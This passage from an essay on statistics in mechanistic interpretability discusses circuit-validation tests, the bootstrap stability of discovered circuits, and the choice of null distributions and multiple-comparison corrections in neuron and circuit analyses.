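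Two circuits that programmers had built into small models passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models, one that continues repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one that completes Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The other two passed none. One finds the recipient in sentences such as "John gave an apple to", and the other picks a later year when a sentence gives the start of a war.

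The null hypothesis in the equivalence and independence tests is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes when the test finds no significant departure from that ideal. A bad circuit can pass if there are so few inputs that the test lacks power, and a good circuit can fail because of a tiny flaw if there are enough inputs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the tests miss a real difference. A researcher could instead accept equivalence only if a confidence interval for the circuit's win rate lies entirely between 40 and 60 percent. A circuit with large errors would still pass if they went in each direction equally often, so the size of the errors matters too.

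The other two tests compare the circuit with random ones. A circuit is "sufficient" if it is closer to the full model's behaviour than at least 90 percent of random circuits. With 100 random circuits and a significance level of 0.05, it has to beat 96 of them. The circuits for recipients and years failed every strict test, so they aren't complete or minimal explanations. But they beat random circuits containing 90 percent of the model, so they clearly aren't random collections of edges.

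The "partial necessity" test checks whether removing a circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. The result can depend on which random circuits form the null. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the one for Python documentation failed when they could come from anywhere in the model, including the candidate circuit itself.

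Removing the entire model also, surprisingly, did less damage than removing only the circuit for recipients or years when the researchers replaced activations with those from an altered prompt, but not when they set activations to zero. Damage from one kind of ablation is therefore not enough to judge a circuit.

### Circuits that change with the data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a discovered circuit depends on the sample of prompts. They used a bootstrap, creating 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole discovery procedure on each. The average IoU between two of the resulting circuits, across three models and three tasks, was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that IoU share 72 percent of their edges.

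The analyst's settings had even larger effects. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, two versions of the procedure found circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the task about years. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 20 and 19 percent of inputs, respectively, but shared only three edges. Their IoU was 0.09, compared with a maximum of 0.36 for circuits of these sizes.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average IoU exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Like the 0.2 rule for brain maps, this new fixed cutoff varies in strictness with size. Replacing one edge lowers the IoU to 6/8 = 0.75 in a circuit of seven edges, but only to 99/101 = 0.98 in a circuit of 100. Some circuits in the study had as few as three edges. Reporting how often each edge appears across the resamples requires no cutoff and shows whether a stable core exists. *Certified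 Circuits* (2026) instead looks for circuits that are guaranteed to stay the same under limited changes to the dataset.

A stable circuit can still be incorrect. For example, a method that always chose the edges with the largest activations could return the same circuit every time, whatever the task.

### Replacing the imported conventions

| Imported convention | Replacement |
|---|---|
| p < 0.001 for each unit | Maximum statistic with the labels of whole texts shuffled, plus a minimum effect size |
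| Minimum cluster of ten units | None in an ordinary layer; in a model trained on a grid, the largest cluster under shuffled labels |
| Top 1 or 10 percent | Several percentages, each with matched ablation controls |
| Fixed cutoff on an ICA map | Standardised units, ranked by weight, with the share of resamples in which each unit recurs |
| Overlap (IoU) above 0.2 | The overlap expected from how often each unit appears in unrelated maps |
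| Correlation above 0.5 between two models' networks | Scores of unrelated models with the same number of texts and components |
| A high raw similarity score | The score relative to shuffled pairings, including the search over layers, and a pair of models with a known relationship for scale |
| Noise ceiling | None for two language models on fixed texts; a second training run can serve as a reference |

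Sometimes it is best not to use a threshold. When the inputs cover every case of interest, as with the 100 single-digit additions, a list of neurons sorted by effect size contains the whole result. A ranked list is also enough for exploratory work, where the top units only suggest what to test next. The researcher should report how many units they searched, because the largest effect among 131,072 units will look impressive even in noise.

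When importance declines gradually, a curve describes it more accurately than a cutoff. Shi and colleagues removed the edges of their circuits one after another, starting with the least important. They could remove about half the edges from the circuit for years, and about a fifth from the one for recipients, with little change in performance. Removing some edges from the circuit for recipients even improved performance, a pattern that no single cutoff could describe. In the localizer example, the researcher could plot damage against the number of ablated units, with a band for the matched controls.

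### Cost, power and the choice of null

Shuffling labels requires no further runs of the model. The worked example has about 63 million activations (480 × 131,072), which take up roughly 250 megabytes. Each shuffle only re-adds these numbers and their squares, so an ordinary computer can do 1,000 shuffles in minutes. Twenty random networks require 9,600 passes with short texts. Ablation takes more computation because each control set needs its own run through the benchmark. Huang avoided this by measuring each head's effect once and averaging the effects in random groups of five heads, and the main GPT-2 analysis took 199 seconds on a laptop processor. This shortcut doesn't measure the effect of removing all five heads at once.

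Twenty shuffles are enough for a p-value below 0.05, but the resulting cutoff, the largest of the 20 values, is imprecise. Over repeated sets of 20 shuffles, the false positive rate averages 4.8 percent, but the rate for a single cutoff can easily lie anywhere from 0.1 to 17 percent. With 999 shuffles, the range narrows to about 3.7 to 6.4 percent. Testing many sets at once also requires more controls. To accept 7 of 24 sets at a false discovery rate of 5 percent, all seven need p-values of at most 7/24 × 0.05, or about 0.0146, so each needs at least 68 controls if the p-value depends only on rank. Zhao and colleagues report corrected p-values as low as 0.002 with 20 controls. Ranks alone can't produce values that low, so they need a further assumption, for example about the shape of the control distribution.

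Strict correction reduces power, but with a language model it is easy to recover that power by adding texts. With 240 texts of each kind, a unit with a true effect of d = 0.3 has a 4 percent chance of passing the Bonferroni threshold in the example and an 11 percent chance of passing the maximum-statistic threshold. With 1,000 texts of each kind, its chance of passing Bonferroni is 96 percent. Adding texts is therefore better than loosening the threshold. If good stimuli are so scarce that there are only ten stories of each kind, the observed effect would have to be about 3.3 standard deviations to pass, so hardly any real difference would be detected.

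Researchers who can accept a few false positives can use a less strict method, controlling the false discovery rate. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this for the latents of sparse autoencoders with knockoffs, which are artificial copies that have the same correlations as the real latents but no link to the label. A latent counts only if it predicts the label sufficiently better than its copy does. Ordinary corrections assume that the researcher knows the list of hypotheses in advance. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for searches in which the number of hypotheses depends on the data, as when one AI model searches another for unusual behaviour and generates new tests as it goes.

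Whatever correction researchers apply, they are still free to choose the null. In the worked example, a researcher could report either 20,800 language units or 56 from valid tests. *The Dead Salmons* recalls an fMRI project in which research groups reached different results from the same data and the same question. It recommends disclosing the null, so that readers can judge whether it was too easy to reject. Researchers can also choose the null before seeing the results, as Huang did for the larger rerun, or run several and report them all. An analysis like the localizer takes so little compute that there is little reason not to do both.
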